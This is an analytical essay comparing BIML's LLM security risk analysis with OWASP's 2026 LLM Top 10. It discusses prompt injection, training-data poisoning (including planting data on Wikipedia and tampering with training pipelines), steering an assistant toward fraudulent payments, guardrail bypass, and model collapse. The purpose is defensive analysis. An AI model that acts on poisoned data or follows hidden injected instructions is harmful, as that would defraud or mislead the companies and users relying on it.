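He is right about the first time an attack appears. But a designer who knew about SQL injection had good reason to worry about any later system that takes instructions and data through the same channel, as LLMs do. An analyst could have marked that weakness on a diagram before anyone had a working attack. BIML did something similar in 2020, when it listed looping as a risk almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

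Grossman's argument also applies only to risks that involve an adversary. He writes that adversaries decide what matters by what they exploit repeatedly, which leaves out problems such as a model learning a wrong date from a carelessly written website. He advises watching and constraining the places where an AI can take action, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems. Someone has to find those places first, and analyzing the system's design is a normal way to do it.

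He has a better case on budgets, and OWASP's 2026 list offers a rough test of it. Invicti, which sells application security tools, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had been based on incidents alone.

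OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so few clean examples reach public databases. If that's true, a company that followed recorded losses would cut the very spending that keeps the losses low. But the explanation suits the practitioners who voted prompt injection first, and a low count looks the same whether a risk is well defended or just small. (An incident count isn't a measure of loss either, because one breach can cost more than a hundred minor failures.)

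Steve Wilson, co-chair of the OWASP project, said in an article by the security company ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions. BIML had no comparable record of incidents in January 2024, so Grossman's advice is more practical now than it would have been then. BIML could use the same incidents if it ever revises its ranking.

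### Easier ways in

Daryan Dehghanpisheh of Protect AI raised a different problem in Dark Reading's article on the report, though he was discussing attackers, not BIML's analysis. He said that attackers usually want to trick an AI model, steal intellectual property from it, or manipulate or extract data. He saw "a whole lot of easier ways" to do all of these. An attacker could look up a company's machine learning engineers on LinkedIn and deceive them by posing as somebody else. On this view, a company with limited time should protect its staff and their accounts before addressing how a model encodes text.

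Attacking models has probably become easier since then, but so has deceiving people. At the April 2026 meeting that Goldman attended, Rob van der Veer said systems like Anthropic's Mythos show that people can now find weaknesses in AI systems faster and at scale. The same newsletter describes a test by *Wired* reporter Will Knight in which several leading models wrote convincing scam messages, though they sometimes failed or refused.

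Some attacks on models don't require a break-in. CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026) cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested. Patrick Fussell of X-Force, IBM's security research group, suggested that an attacker could plant bad data on Wikipedia just before a vendor collects it. But he also said that much of the concern comes from academic studies, and CSO Online found very few confirmed cases of large-scale poisoning at companies. Dehghanpisheh's view of what attackers prefer still looks about right, at least for poisoning.

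The objection that attackers can get in by deceiving an engineer does less harm to BIML's analysis than it seems to, because the design of the system determines what they can do next. Fussell gave the example of an intruder who makes small changes to the process a company uses to train its own model. That intruder could have got in through Dehghanpisheh's fake LinkedIn contact, and a component-by-component review would show the company that nobody checks the training data after it is assembled.

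### Wrong answers as a security problem

Recursive pollution is BIML's top risk, but some security people would say it doesn't belong on a security list. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, Rich Harang made that complaint about OWASP's entry on misinformation. Harang works on LLM security and had contributed to the previous edition. He thought the entry's content was fine and that developers and users need to know about misinformation, but he didn't think it belonged on a list of security risks because it is "not really strictly a security issue".

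Harang was writing about OWASP and didn't mention BIML. His objection would apply more strongly to BIML, because recursive pollution is even less like an attack than misinformation is. Misinformation at least reaches a user, whereas recursive pollution slightly degrades a later model for everyone.

OWASP has since moved the other way, raising misinformation from ninth place to seventh in 2026 and counting it among the top threats by number of incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners had voted it near the bottom, according to Invicti, the widest gap on the list between votes and recorded incidents. OWASP explains that model output now drives other software, so a wrong answer can cause a wrong action. Invicti gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a critical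 vulnerability that a coding assistant made up.

Harang can keep his position despite these numbers. ReversingLabs explains that the incidents came from a database of AI harms as well as from vulnerability databases. A database of AI harms will naturally contain many wrong answers. The count is good evidence that misinformation does damage, which he never denied.

A better reply is that a mistake and an attack can leave a company in the same position. McGraw told CSO Online that the difference between pollution and poisoning "is simply intent". If an assistant relies on an outdated manual and gives an employee access to the payroll system, the company has the same hole in its access controls as it would if a thief had edited the manual. BIML is right to call bad data a security risk in a case like that. The label fits much less well when a chatbot gets the year of a treaty wrong, and most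 of the errors that recursive pollution spreads are probably closer to this second case.

### Working with 81 risks

No critic seems to have asked in print whether anyone can use the list. BIML wrote it for security executives, machine learning engineers, developers who build applications on LLMs, and regulators. A developer will want to know how likely each risk is, how much damage it could do, and what to do about it. BIML's results page offers "a baseline and a set of risks to consider". Neither that page nor the report's summary mentions likelihood or potential damage, and the 2020 analysis that BIML adapted estimated neither, even for its top ten risks.

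Any probabilities assigned to the risks in early 2024 would have been guesses, and made-up probabilities can be worse than none. Still, a team with money for five improvements gets little help in choosing among the 71 risks outside the top ten. OWASP's list is easier to work from. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the list groups protective measures for sensitive information disclosure into tiers so that a team can introduce them gradually. An appendix maps all ten of OWASP's risks to nine other security frameworks.

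The 23 black-box risks are the hardest test of design-level analysis, because an application builder can't change the decisions behind them. Builders also have no good way to compare models, according to BIML's summary on jmason.ie, which makes it hard to switch to a better one. They can't repair a model either, since Harang wrote that he knew of no good way to deal with one trained on bad data except to retrain it from the start and distribute the new version, which only the vendor can do. The report's suggestions for regulators may help eventually, but they won't help a builder who has to release a product this year.

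Builders can limit the damage, though. OWASP advises them to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's restrictions, and to constrain what the model may do and where its output can go. CSO Online gives the example of a purchasing assistant that somebody steers towards fraudulent payment instructions. The company that built it may never learn whether the cause was poisoned training data, a polluted web page or a hostile email. In all three cases, it can still check every new account number against its supplier records and have an employee approve the first payment. OWASP has also taken over an Agent Control Standard, meant to help developers enforce such limits while an AI agent is running.

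Companies can also clean up the data they feed their models, which is outside the vendor's black box. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO Online that this data comes from old shared folders, email archives and conflicting databases, sometimes in 13 different places.

An application builder can do a lot to limit the consequences of the 23 risks without the disclosure that BIML wants. This works best when the model takes actions that other software can check. If the product is the model's answer, such as a summary of a medical article, there may be nothing to check it against, and knowing what data the vendor trained the model on becomes more valuable.

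### Guardrails that never hold for good

At the April 2026 meeting, Apostol Vassilev of NIST argued that no finite set of guardrails, meaning rules and filters around a model, is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Both sides could use this argument. Goldman reports that Vassilev thinks companies should keep updating the guardrails against known exploits, have their own staff look for new hostile prompts, and fix the defences before attackers strike. They should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits difficult and expensive to find.

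If every set of filters can be bypassed, the weakness is in the model and remains even after a company has blocked a thousand hostile prompts. The premise therefore supports BIML's case for design-level analysis.

The remedy helps BIML's opponents more. Vassilev tests to make attacks harder, not to certify the system, and he doesn't expect to finish, so McGraw's objection to passing a test and declaring victory doesn't apply. The remedy does include the red teaming that McGraw holds in contempt, and fixing one exploit after another resembles the "penetrate and patch" of the 1990s, but software companies then patched in the hope that each fix had solved the problem.

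BIML also doesn't offer a way to stop hostile prompts. It asks vendors to disclose how they built their models, but a model would still follow instructions hidden in an email even if its vendor had disclosed everything. Until someone designs a model that reliably separates instructions from data, Vassilev's routine is the more useful advice on prompts. The routine doesn't help with recursive pollution or data debt, because nobody can find those by trying more prompts. But his point about recovery does concern design, since a company can limit the damage only if it has decided beforehand what the model can access.

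### McGraw's claim that LLMs don't reason

In 2024 McGraw told Farrow that LLMs only predict words and that there was "no possibility of thought or concepts" in them. The analysis relies on that claim in its description of improper use, one of its top ten risks.

The claim has not held up well. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, and the models had to write full proofs in ordinary language. Models have since proved results that professional mathematicians had left open.

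McGraw could reply that the models still produce their output a word at a time and don't work the way a mathematician's mind does. Both may be true, but finding a new proof is what people normally mean by mathematical reasoning, and "word predictor" no longer gives readers a good idea of what to expect from these systems.

This undermines McGraw and Farrow's argument for listing improper use as a risk. Farrow asked whether medicine was about word prediction, and McGraw agreed that it wasn't, so an LLM was the wrong tool. Mathematics isn't about word prediction either. A better reason for caution in medicine is that mistakes are harder to catch. Proof-checking software will reject a bad proof, while a hospital may discover a bad diagnosis only when the patient gets worse. Improper use can stay on the list for that reason, but whether a use is improper then depends on how often the model gets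 that job wrong and who would notice.

Most of the other risks don't depend on whether the model reasons. A vendor that doesn't disclose its training data creates the same problem for its customers either way.

### Recursive pollution since 2024

As evidence for its top risk, BIML cited an experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a language model, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The output got steadily worse, an effect they named model collapse. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* describes one case in which a prompt about medieval buildings eventually produced a list of jackrabbits.

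The result depends heavily on what happens to the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of models. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, the models deteriorated, as Shumailov's had. When the output was added to the original data, they didn't collapse. The web is more like the second case, because old pages mostly stay up while new ones appear. The finding is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that models trained on the web will avoid collapse, because the models tested were small and the proportion of machine-written text on the web keeps rising.

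Developers also train on model output deliberately. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had a model generate many solutions to problems, kept the correct ones, and used about 600,000 of these examples for further training, and the model improved. BIML's report, as Decipher quotes it, says that "ML systems should not eat their own output". That was wrong as a general rule, because model output can be good training material once somebody has checked it. The danger comes from training on unchecked output.

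In May 2026 CSO Online reported that McGraw still saw recursive pollution as the most important long-term risk, and he described the same feedback loop as in 2024. In early 2024 he had warned that without quick action there would be too much pollution to ever get under control. Chatbots have been filling the web with text since late 2022, yet the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024. If pollution is holding them back, other improvements have more than made up for it.

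That doesn't settle the other half of BIML's claim, which is about particular errors. A model can get better at mathematics and still learn the wrong year for a treaty from a page that an older chatbot wrote, and no general benchmark would show it. To find out how often this happens, a researcher would have to trace individual mistakes from one model's answers onto the web and into the next model's training data. Vendors could do that, but outsiders mostly can't because they can't see the training data.
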